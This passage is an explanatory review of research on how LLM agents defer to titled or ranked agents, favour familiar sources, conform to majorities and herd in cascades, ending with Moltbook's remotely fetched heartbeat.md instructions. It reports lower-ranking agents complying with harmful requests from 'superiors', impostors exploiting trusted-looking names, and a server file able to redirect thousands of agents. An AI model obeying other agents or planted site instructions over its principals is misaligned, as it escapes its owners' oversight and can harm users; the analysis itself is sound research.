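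*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) let agents argue freely, whereas the medical experiment fixed the authority's opinion in advance. Two agents took turns discussing which of two pieces of writing was better until each had spoken six times. The researchers chose this task because it rarely has a correct answer, so agents would not converge simply because one of them was right.

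The first speaker was always an ordinary agent called "General Public". The second had one of nine titles, which the researchers sorted into three kinds of power using a theory from social psychology. Judge, Foreman and Management stood for formal position; Supervisor, Leader and Mentor for personal respect; and Specialist, Expert and Attorney for expertise. The instructions were otherwise identical. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 each debated 80 pairs of texts from the FairEval dataset and 60 from the Topical-Chat dataset.

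Both agents scored the two texts out of ten, and the text an agent scored higher counted as its choice. Choi and colleagues measured how often the ordinary agent's choice at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 matched the titled agent's choice at turn 2, after the titled agent had first spoken. A rise in agreement after turn 1 meant that the ordinary agent had moved towards the titled agent's initial view.

Agreement rose in most conditions, and most of the change came by turn 4. For example, when DeepSeek R1 debated FairEval texts with an "Expert", agreement rose from 82.5% to 92.5%. But the effects of the title and the arguments cannot be separated in free debates, because an agent playing an expert may argue differently.

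In the second experiment, Choi and colleagues therefore kept the words of debates between two ordinary agents and changed only the second speaker's title. This table gives the agreement rates for FairEval, with the unchanged debates in the first row.

| Second speaker | GPT-4o, turn 1 | GPT-4o, turn 4 | DeepSeek R1, turn 1 | DeepSeek R1, turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Public | 91.3% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
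| Judge | 53.8% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% |
| Leader | 70.0% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 100.0% |
| Expert | 65.0% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 98.8% |

The largest differences are at turn 1, before the titled agent had spoken. The ordinary agent had no reason yet to choose differently, so the lower agreement must come mainly from the titled agent's choice at turn 2. A second agent labelled "General Public" usually went along with the first speaker, while a "Judge" or an "Expert" more often chose for itself. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents in authoritative roles hold their position while ordinary agents are flexible enough to change theirs.

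There is strong evidence that the ordinary agent is flexible, but its flexibility does not depend much on the other agent's title. With DeepSeek R1, two ordinary agents disagreed on five of the 80 FairEval pairs at turn 1 and on one by turn 4. When the second agent was an "Expert", disagreements fell from twelve to one. The ordinary agent gave way almost every time in both cases, and the title mattered because it created more disagreements for the ordinary agent to give way on. With GPT-4o, disagreements fell from seven to one between ordinary agents, but only from 28 to 24 when one agent was an "Expert".

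Whether titled agents hold their position is less certain. The comparison used their turn 2 choice throughout, so it shows they were more independent of the first speaker, but not that they would have resisted ten more turns of argument.

Part of GPT-4o's weaker response came from titled agents that took no side. In the free debates, GPT-4o's titled agents gave both texts the same score in 12% to 45% of cases, compared with 6% or less for DeepSeek R1. Between turns 1 and 4, agreement fell by an average of 31 to 36 points when GPT-4o's titled agents were neutral, depending on the kind of power, and rose by 29 to 36 points when they took a side. Part of both changes could have come from ordinary agents that started out undecided and then picked a side on their own.

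Choi and colleagues also conclude that expertise and personal respect have more influence than formal position. GPT-4o's results support this, since agreement in its free FairEval debates rose by an average of about 2 points for the formal titles and about 8 for each of the other two groups. But DeepSeek R1's average gains on the same texts were between 10 and 12 points for all three groups, which does not support the conclusion. The grouping is also debatable, because a supervisor usually has a formal position, whether or not anyone respects them.

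### Superiors and subordinates

In these debates only one agent had a title that suggested authority. Anvesh Rao Vijjini of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and his colleagues gave both agents a rank in a study published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, they paired agents as principal and teacher or as manager and employee. They generated hundreds of conversations of 10 to 15 exchanges and repeated the exercise with six language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Llama.

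The lower-ranking agents were easier to persuade than the higher-ranking ones. They were also more likely to comply with harmful requests, though some of these were low-stakes, such as telling a dirty joke. The difference in persuasion concerns informational authority, and the difference in compliance concerns directive authority.

Higher-ranking agents also used more plural pronouns, such as "we" and "our", and lower-ranking agents were more likely to match their partner's choice of words. Vijjini attributes the patterns to the models copying the human conversations they were trained on. That seems plausible for pronouns and word choice, which the models could have learned from dialogue without any instruction about rank.

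Science News reports that some of the effects were subtle and that lower-ranking agents sometimes persuaded their superiors too. The comparison between superiors and subordinates also doesn't show whether a "teacher" who gives way to a "principal" does so because of the principal's rank or because an agent playing a subordinate gives way to anyone. The second explanation is worth testing because a title changed how its holder behaved in the debates. An experimenter could pair the teacher with another teacher and see whether the first becomes harder to persuade.

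### Names that models already know

A source's name can work like a title if the model learned something about that source during training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) call this a latent source preference, an implicit preference for certain sources that predictably affects which information a model chooses. They tested twelve models on news outlets, research venues and online shops.

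In the indirect test, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning, each tagged with a different outlet, and picked the one it judged to have higher journalistic standards. The researchers controlled for the order of the stories and repeated the test for every pair of outlets. An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons that it won. If a model judged only the content, every outlet would score about 50%.

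Many sources scored far from 50%, often for the good reason that the models took account of what each source is known for. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. The retailer BestBuy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

Other preferences had less to do with competence. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X. The model evidently did not connect the two. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by choosing an identity that resembles a trusted one.

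The researchers also replaced names with credentials. Models consistently preferred research venues with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a venue's recent articles. Follower counts had inconsistent effects, and some models preferred sources with fewer followers. The models' response to a source's age depended on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date, although both contain the same information.

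Asking a model which sources it trusts was an unreliable way to find out. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour sources with fewer followers on X, but when it chose between articles, it gave more weight to those from sources with more followers.

Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest the rankings are similar because the models' training data overlap. If so, their choices are not fully independent evidence.

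### When the preferred source has the worse offer

Showing a model identical content from two sources makes a source preference easy to detect, but even a very weak preference can determine the choice. A model could choose one newspaper over another in 96% of such cases and still switch when the other had a slightly better article. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured whether source preferences persist despite such differences.

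Twelve agent models received 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or scholarly papers. The agents searched the web, got up to ten results at a time and selected the ones they considered suitable. A separate language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, using only the title and text with the source names removed. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

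The researchers then paired results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. Because an agent may favour whatever is at the top of a list, they showed it every list in all possible rotations, so that each result appeared once in every position. To compare websites that had faced different competitors, they estimated a rating β for each one. A website's preference score is

$$\tau = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{e^{\beta}+1+\nu e^{\beta/2}}$$

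where an average website has β = 0 and ν reflects how often the agent selects both results or neither. The score is the expected difference between how often the agent selects the website's results and those of an average website. If ν were 2, for example, a rating of 0.6 would give a score of 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

All twelve models preferred some websites and avoided others. Song and colleagues examined the four most frequent websites in each domain. In 110 of the resulting 144 model-website combinations, the preference was statistically significant, with a median score of +15 points for preferred websites and −18 for avoided ones. Every model preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

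The agent's preference for certain websites often outweighed a requirement that the user had asked for. The researchers compared pairs in which one result met every requirement that the other met, plus one more, and counted only the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The median rate of choosing the worse result was 68% when it came from a preferred website and the better one came from an avoided website, 19% when both websites were neutral, and 2% when the preferred website had the better result and the avoided website had the worse one.

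These figures may still overstate the influence of the name. A website's results might have better photographs, clearer descriptions or other advantages missing from the list of requirements. The researchers also used the same runs to classify websites and to count worse choices, so any such advantage would affect both the classification and the count.

Two further experiments partly address this problem. In the first, Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and masked the source names. The preference weakened, then grew again when they restored the addresses and names. In the second, they kept each result's title and content and changed only its stated source. Every model in every domain selected the same content more often when it was attributed to a preferred source than to an avoided one. The source name therefore has an effect of its own, although the 68% figure does not isolate that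 effect.

None of these sources was an AI agent, but agents face a similar decision when they choose between tools, package lists or advisers. They might choose a package list under a famous developer's name over a more accurate one from an unknown agent. A new agent cannot have a reputation in older models' training data, so other agents would have to judge it by something else, such as its credentials or its resemblance to a name they know.

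### Can a prompt remove the preference?

Telling a model to ignore the source does not seem to help much. Khan and colleagues found such instructions largely ineffective, although simple prompts could change which Amazon sellers a model preferred. In the medical experiment, a warning that authorities can be wrong prevented no errors.

Song and colleagues had more success with prompts that addressed why a model might rely on the source. They suspected that agents use a website's reputation to fill in missing information. For example, if neither of two hotel listings mentions parking, an agent might assume that the hotel on the more familiar website is more likely to have it. A prompt that countered such preconceptions reduced the preference, as did supplying the missing information.

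The two findings are compatible. An agent that has to choose a hotel without knowing about the parking must guess, and telling it to disregard the website doesn't give it a better way to choose, while information about parking does. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the wording of the prompt may not be the only reason their results differ.

Training can create a preference for one source. Song and colleagues trained agents on pairs of better and worse results using direct preference optimization, a standard method. When the better result came more often from one source, the agents learned to prefer that source. Balancing the pairs so that no source had an advantage reduced an existing preference, which suggests that developers could reduce source preferences during training even where instructions fail.

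### Why did rank make no difference in one study?

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that models respond to status. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether agents publicly support a norm more often when someone of higher rank has endorsed it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy as a group, such as a return to the office five days a week. Sixteen received private reasons to oppose it, and four received reasons to support it.

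The scenarios had five levels of authority, ranging from a few people casually mentioning the norm to a chief executive, a government or another top authority mandating it. Eight models each ran all 100 scenarios. Conformity was the share of privately opposed agents whose public statements were supportive or neutral.

Conformity averaged 88% across the models at the lowest level and 80% at the next, with no steady rise after that. A pooled test found a significant difference between the levels (p = 0.005), but six of the eight models showed none individually. YS concludes that agents respond to a stated norm but give little weight to the authority behind it.

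A ceiling effect could explain part of this. Kimi-K2.7 conformed 94% of the time overall, so a higher rank could hardly have raised that. But GPT-4o-mini conformed only 64% of the time, so it had plenty of room to conform more. A ceiling also cannot explain why the average was highest at the lowest rank.

A more serious problem is that YS used a different set of 20 scenarios for each level of rank, so a chief executive's mandate and a casual remark never concerned the same policy. Differences between policies could easily hide an effect of rank or create the appearance of one, particularly as average conformity differed by 18 points between subjects such as politics and social relationships. YS balanced the subjects across the levels, but two policies on the same subject can still differ in how hard they are to oppose. The pooled test counts 160 runs at each level, but these are eight models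 responding to the same 20 scenarios, so it probably exaggerates how much evidence there is. For individual models, 20 scenarios per level may be too few to detect a modest effect.

The levels may also have differed less than their names suggest. The prompt that generated the scenarios required dissent to be socially risky at every level. In one scenario at the middle level, a homeowners' association is considering a ban on petrol leaf blowers, and opponents risk looking hostile to the environment. If disagreeing with a casual remark in another scenario carried a similar risk, the agents had the same reason to keep quiet no matter who had spoken.

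The opposed agents were also told to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which could have outweighed any effect of rank. When YS removed this instruction and a statement that others seemed to support the policy, Llama 3.3 70B's conformity fell from 92% to 52%, while Kimi-K2.7's barely changed. YS did not compare ranks under these conditions, so rank might matter when agents aren't told to fit in.

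Counting neutral statements as conformity could also hide an effect. If an agent responded to a casual remark with a vague comment and to a chief executive's order with enthusiastic support, both responses would count equally as conformity.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure something different from the medical one. A senior clinician's experience is evidence about which treatment works, but a chief executive's rank is not much evidence about whether working in an office five days a week is a good idea. The opposed agents already had their own reasons against it, and the experiment measured whether they would express those reasons in public. An agent could stay silent after the chief executive's order without accepting that the policy was a good idea.

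This distinction doesn't explain why Vijjini's lower-ranking agents were more willing to comply with harmful requests, where rank is no evidence either. But in those conversations, the superior was present and asked a subordinate directly. In YS's scenarios, the authority was usually part of the background, and the agents spoke to a group in which nobody had been told to give orders.

The results would also be consistent with each other if a small sign of authority were enough and a stronger one added little. The medical experiment compared a remark about experience with no remark, while YS only compared weak endorsements with strong ones. DeepSeek R1 responded similarly to formal, personal and expert titles, which fits this explanation, but GPT-4o did not.

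A better test would present the same policy at all five levels and with no endorsement, and would drop the instruction to fit in. Researchers would count neutral statements separately and ask the agents privately afterwards whether they had changed their minds. If conformity rose between no endorsement and a casual remark but not between a casual remark and a mandate, any sign of authority would be enough to increase it. If conformity rose with every level, the earlier result would probably reflect the choice of scenarios.

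## How can many agents come to follow one source without being told to?

A group can come to depend on one source even when no member has a title and all are equally reliable. This can happen because agents keep averaging their opinions, because later agents draw conclusions from earlier agents' choices, or because agents with many links attract more. Economists, statisticians and physicists worked out the mathematics of these processes before language models existed, and researchers have since looked for them in populations of language-model agents.

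### Repeated averaging

Suppose agents A, B and C each estimate how likely version 2.1 of a package is to install correctly. In every round, each agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of everyone's previous estimates, including its own. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this model in 1974. If *x*(*t*) lists the estimates in round *t*, and each row of the matrix *W* holds the weights one agent uses, then

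$$x(t+1) = W x(t), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here A gives its own estimate a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, while B and C each give half their weight to their own estimate and half to A's. If A starts at 90% and the others at 40%, A moves to 80% after one round and the others to 65%. After two rounds they are at 77% and 72.5%, and all three eventually settle at about 75.7%.

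This final value is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the weights measure each agent's influence. An agent's influence *s* is the sum of every agent's influence multiplied by the weight that agent gives it, much as a PageRank score depends on the scores of the nodes that link to it. For A,

$$s_A = 0.8\,s_A + 0.5\,s_B + 0.5\,s_C$$

The three influences add up to 1, so *s<sub>A</sub>* is 5/7, or about 71%, and B and C have about 14% each.

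A has this influence even if it knows no more than the others. Part of the influence comes from the high weight A gives its own estimate. If A gave itself a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, its influence would fall to 50%, even though B and C would trust it as much as before. If A ignored the others completely, everyone would end up with A's estimate.

A larger group doesn't necessarily dilute A's influence. Suppose each of fifty agents splits its weight equally between itself and A, and A spreads its remaining 0.2 evenly among them. The equation has the same solution, so A keeps 71% of the influence and the fifty share the rest.

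Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out in 2010 when a large group that averages in this way reaches the truth, according to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021). Their agents start with independent estimates that are right on average. As the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) describes this as a requirement that no agent be too prominent in the network.

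The reason is visible in the variance of the consensus. If each starting estimate has variance σ², then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{consensus}) = \sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2 \le \sigma^2 \max_i s_i$$

As the largest influence goes to zero, the error does too. With fifty followers and A holding 71% of the influence, the sum stays above 0.51, so the fifty-one agents together are about as accurate as two independent agents.

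The model assumes that agents never revise their weights and don't notice when an estimate repeats something they have already heard. It also works badly if some agents break the rule, and *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) looks for a simple alternative that still works when they do.

Language models don't seem to average like this. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports 315 experiments in which prompts told some agents to give their own opinion 80% of the weight and other agents to give theirs 60%. The agents did reach a consensus, but DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether their final opinions were for, neutral or against 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

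Averaging also cannot take a group outside the range of its starting opinions. If everyone starts between 40% and 90%, nobody can end at 95%. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that some model families do end up outside this range, possibly because agents exchange arguments as well as estimates, and a good argument can make everyone more confident than anyone was at first.

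An observer also cannot infer influence from who reads whom. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a model that multiplies a reader's exposure to each source by that source's "social power", then concentrates the reader's limited attention on the strongest sources.

### How two early choices can decide all later ones

In an information cascade, later agents copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this kind of herding in 1992.

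Suppose agents decide one after another whether to install version 2.1. Before any tests, the version is equally likely to work or fail. Each agent first runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and it can see what earlier agents chose but not their test results. The version is in fact broken, but the first two tests pass.

| Agent | Own test | Inferred from earlier choices | Odds that the version works | Choice |
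|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Nothing | 2.3 to 1 | Install |
| 2 | Pass | One pass | 5.4 to 1 | Install |
| 3 | Fail | Two passes | 2.3 to 1 | Install |
| 4 | Fail | Two passes | 2.3 to 1 | Install |
| 5 | Fail | Two passes | 2.3 to 1 | Install |

Agent 3 installs because two passes outweigh one failure. It would also have installed if its own test had passed, so agent 4 learns nothing from agent 3's choice. Agent 4 is therefore in the same position and installs too, as does every agent after it, even if every later test fails.

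*Steering the Herd* (2025) gives the general condition. Let *b* be the probability that the version works, judging only by the public history, and let *q* be the reliability of the next agent's test. As long as

$$1-q \le b \le q$$

the agent follows its own test and its choice reveals the result. Outside that range, its choice reveals nothing and *b* stops changing. In the example, *b* is 0.70 after one installation and 0.84 after two, which is above *q*. At exactly 0.70, a failed test would leave agent 2 indifferent, and the example assumes that it would then follow the test.

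The first two tests are both wrong with probability 0.09 and both right with probability 0.49. If they disagree, the third agent starts afresh. The group therefore ends up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time. If 101 agents instead published their test results and took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

A cascade of careful agents is easy to break. Suppose agent 20 has a test that the others know to be 90% reliable, and the version fails it. That result is evidence of 9 to 1 against the version, which outweighs the 5.4 to 1 in favour, so agent 20 refuses to install it. The refusal lowers *b* to 0.38, and the next agent goes back to using its own test.

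Agents that mistake every installation for a separate successful test are much harder to dissuade. After ten installations, they would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1, although the correct odds are still 5.4 to 1. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies agents that learn naively from a sequence of earlier choices and finds that the early agents have undue influence on the group's final beliefs.

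The first two agents have a form of informational authority here only because they went first. Any other two agents with the same results would have had the same effect. This authority also depends on later agents seeing the earlier agents' choices but not the evidence behind them, so a group that shared its test logs would soon discover the problem.

### Links that attract links

Sources can also gain followers because they are easier to find. In the preferential attachment model that Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, new nodes join a network one at a time. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes the probability that a newcomer links to an existing node as proportional to the number of links that node already has. Under this rule, a package list with 30 links is three times as likely to get the next one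 as a list with 10.

If each newcomer makes *m* links, then after *t* arrivals the network has about *mt* links with 2*mt* ends. A node with *k* links therefore gains new ones at a rate of *k*/(2*t*), which gives

$$k(t) = m\sqrt{\frac{t}{t_i}}$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is when the node arrived. Once there are 1,000 nodes, the tenth to arrive has on average ten times the links it started with, while the 250th has only twice as many. The quality of a node does not appear in the formula.

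Luck can also affect which source most agents follow. Suppose two identical lists have one user each, and every new user picks a list with probability proportional to its current number of users. The first few choices change the shares much more than later ones do. In the long run, the first list's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one list ends up with more than 90% of users.

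The assumption that newcomers respond only to existing links is strong, since an agent could also test a list or read its error reports. But copying can produce the same pattern even if no agent looks at link counts. In *A model of opinion dynamics evolving via a preferential attachment mechanism* (2026), newcomers are more likely to consult agents whom earlier arrivals have often sampled and imitated.

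### Groups that follow the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how strongly language models follow a majority when they have no other basis for choosing. Half the agents start with one meaningless opinion, "k", and half with another, "z". A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' opinions under random names, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. The agent has no memory, gets no reward and is not told to agree.

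Let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

The number β is the majority force. Suppose 60% of the group supports "k". An agent with β = 0 still chooses at random. With β = 1 it chooses "k" about 60% of the time, and with β = 3 about 77%. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the others.

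A small majority tends to disappear when β is below 1 and to grow when β is above 1. Even then, a few agents may keep switching at random and prevent full agreement. De Marzo and colleagues calculated that a group of *N* agents will agree completely within a reasonable time only if β is above roughly ½ log *N*, a threshold of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The group size at which β dropped below the threshold is the largest that can be expected to agree.

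| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

These model versions all date from 2024, so the limits are weak evidence about current ones. The evidence is also weaker for large groups, because GPT-4 Turbo's measured time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

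The most advanced models barely changed their behaviour when De Marzo and colleagues reworded the prompt, which had called the other agents "friends" and so might have encouraged conformity. The other wordings included a neutral reference to "people". The names of the opinions mattered more. When the choice was between "yes" and "no", models strongly favoured "yes" regardless of the other agents' opinions.

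Following a majority is different from following one agent. In this formula, only the size of the majority affects an agent's next choice, so no agent has more influence than another. There was also no correct answer, so an agent that joined the majority was not ignoring any evidence.

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints. In the first, models compared the lengths of lines and did similar visual tasks, which they always got right alone. When told that a group had chosen a wrong answer, they began to give it too, and did so more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

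In the second study, groups of 50 agents chose between opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. A few agents that always supported one side could win the rest over, and the others kept that opinion after those agents had left, by then following the majority among themselves.

### A convention that nobody chose

Agents can also agree without seeing the whole group. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025) uses a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger population.

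Groups of 24 agents agreed on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so within about 15 rounds with three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

The winning letter depended on more than chance. In games with only the letters Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, this had risen to 56.3%. The model reacted differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. After playing Q against a partner's M, then M against a partner's Q, it went back to Q 45.1% of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to M 84.8% of the time. Testing the model once in isolation would not have revealed this collective bias.

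Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the losing letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. The range partly reflects how strong the convention was, because it took fewer committed agents to overturn a letter that the model was biased against. Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned their weaker letter even when none of them were committed.

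The Llama 3 70B groups had 48 members, so 2% was a single agent. This seems to be the closest these experiments come to a whole population following one source, but the other agents met it at random, responded to its letter, and had no way to recognise it or seek it out. A convention that a single anonymous agent could overturn was probably close to collapsing anyway.

The thresholds also depend on how long the experiment runs. For the other models, the group had to switch within 30 rounds, and a smaller committed group might have succeeded with more time. When agents average their opinions, even one agent that never changes its own eventually brings the others to its view. Agents in the naming game, however, forget. In a group of 24, an ordinary agent meets a lone committed agent in about one of every 23 interactions and remembers only its last five.

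Critics have argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, because the models may be repeating what they learned about naming games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this criticism. Leakage could explain why agents converge, but it seems a less natural explanation for a preference for M that appears only in the third interaction.

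Chance may matter less in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that above a critical size, simulated populations settle on the outcome that a deterministic calculation predicts. An early accident that could decide a small group's convention might therefore make no difference in a large group.

### What happens when the options differ in quality?

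Unlike letters, some package lists are better than others. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow early choices when they can also judge the options themselves. Agents saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one "world" of 1,440 agents who couldn't see others' choices, and 16 worlds of 720 agents who saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In eight of the 16 worlds, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

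Small early differences grew, so the songs that did well varied between worlds, which should not have happened if agents had relied on their own judgment. The recommendations of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent world did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when agents saw the counts in random order, and for all 13 when the counts also determined the order.

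The experiment copied an earlier one in which people downloaded songs. The language models' recommendations moved away from independent judgments about nine times as far as people's downloads had when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ordered by popularity. The models' recommendations were also less likely to recover as more choices came in. The comparison is rough because the people heard real music, while the models read lyrics.

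Some of this herding was reasonable, because an agent choosing which four songs to examine knew only their titles, while the counts came from agents who had read the lyrics. Choices in the independent world also reflect a model's taste without social influence, which is not a correct answer. Early choices therefore displaced later judgments but did not necessarily make those judgments worse.

More capable models herded less in this experiment but followed the majority more strongly in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible because the majority is the only information available when the two options are meaningless letters, whereas lyrics give a capable model something else to judge by. How strongly a model follows a majority of strangers on an arbitrary choice may therefore be a poor predictor of how it behaves when it has evidence of its own.

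Agents can also copy too readily when they can measure quality. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched a space for the location with the best payoff and saw their neighbours' guesses. Language models copied a neighbour in 77% of cases in the default version and 86% in a variant, compared with 54% for people. Their copying was less closely related to payoffs than people's. However, the study counted any guess close enough to a neighbour's previous one as copying. The models tended to start from the same place, so some of their guesses may have been close together without any copying.

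An agent's choice can also depend on how many of its neighbours have already made it. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents whether to share a post after showing them how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. A single agent's responses to different numbers were enough to predict whether a post would spread through a whole network, while measurements that ignored the number of contacts failed to predict this. Sharing a post doesn't mean believing it, but the result suggests that developers could detect a tendency to cascade before connecting thousands of agents.

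### Choosing whom to link to or copy

In the experiments so far, agents chose between options, but the experimenters decided whose choices each agent saw. An agent on an open network can often choose its own sources.

When language models know only how many links each node has, they can favour popular nodes more strongly than in the classical preferential attachment model, where less popular nodes still gain some links. In a simulation of 200 nodes in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), newcomers linked only to nodes with many links, so the network came to resemble a star. The agents might have chosen differently if they had also known which nodes gave good answers.

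In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew networks of 100 agents that answered questions or debated. One agent sent another a message meant to persuade it to connect, and the recipient decided how much communication to allow. When the agents differed only in their models, those with the stronger model usually became more central.

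Roles could reverse this. Among agents running the same Gemini model, "Explainers" became more central than "Verifiers", and they remained so when the researchers gave the Verifiers a stronger model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect because the more capable agents stay on the margins.

In the experiment, a program chose which agents could connect, and it picked each type more often the more communication that type already had. The experiment therefore does not show that preferential attachment arises from the agents' decisions alone. The program chose at random within each type, so a popular Explainer had no advantage over an unpopular one. This means the results show which types of agent gained prominence, but not how one agent pulls ahead of others of its type. The measure of influence, outgoing communication divided by incoming, also favours roles that give information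 over roles that check it.

Prominence still affected accuracy. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy reduced the weight of communication from Explainers to Verifiers, the share of correct answers rose modestly if the less reliable agents were central and fell if the more reliable ones were. In Golub and Jackson's terms, a very influential agent is a problem when everyone is equally well informed, but a group can benefit from giving more influence to members who know more.

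*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents decided for themselves whom to copy. Ten agents repeatedly chose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before each choice, an agent could look at what one peer had chosen and earned, but reasoning about peers and making the choice used the same limited token budget. A simple algorithm that treated each peer as one more option to explore earned significantly more with access to peers than without. None of the three language models gained a clear advantage from that access when using the same number of tokens.

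The main reason was that agents stopped looking once they saw a good option, so the group tried far fewer of the 25 options. Bad choices were not the main thing being copied. With GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option had a higher average payoff than anything the agent had found alone in 93.2% of comparable cases. Each agent's decision to copy was reasonable, but together they explored too little, much as the installers in a cascade stopped adding evidence to the public record.

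In a second experiment, agents wrote files of instructions for solving tasks, copied one another's files and revised them. With access to peers, GLM-5.3-Flash improved sooner and GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens for learning, but neither clearly outperformed independent learners at the same cost. By the end, most agents' instructions descended from one or two of the group's first revisions. An agent that copied a late version may never have looked at the agent that wrote the first one. The first agent could therefore shape what the whole group did without the others knowing whose work they were using.

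## Did lasting leaders arise on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents?

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans may only watch. It launched on 28 January 2026, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The experiments in the previous section mostly put interchangeable agents through short tasks. Agents on Moltbook had names and public histories, so the site is a good place to check whether a persistent identity helps an agent become a leader.

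Moltbook was designed for agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. To sign up, the owner gave the agent a link, the agent registered itself, and the owner confirmed it by email and with a post on X. The agent could then post and reply in any of thousands of topic communities, called submolts, by sending requests to the site's servers.

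The site had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, as Li and colleagues note, and claimed about 2.8 million when Meta bought it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 120,800 agents had posted by 9 March.

### Instructions from the site

Agents regularly fetched instructions from Moltbook itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the files an agent installed on joining included an instruction to add a recurring task, which was to download a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. Agents did this every few hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February. The site therefore had directive authority by design, and this authority was assigned because owners had agreed to the installation. Anyone who could edit heartbeat.md could change what thousands of agents did within the hour.

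Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to examine what happened after six changes. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Posts then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. Part of the drop may have been the end of a surge, because posts had risen from 12,176 to 31,629 a day after a change in late February. The data also cover only four days of the new version.

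After another change limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. If the server enforced the limits, the drop is weak evidence of obedience.

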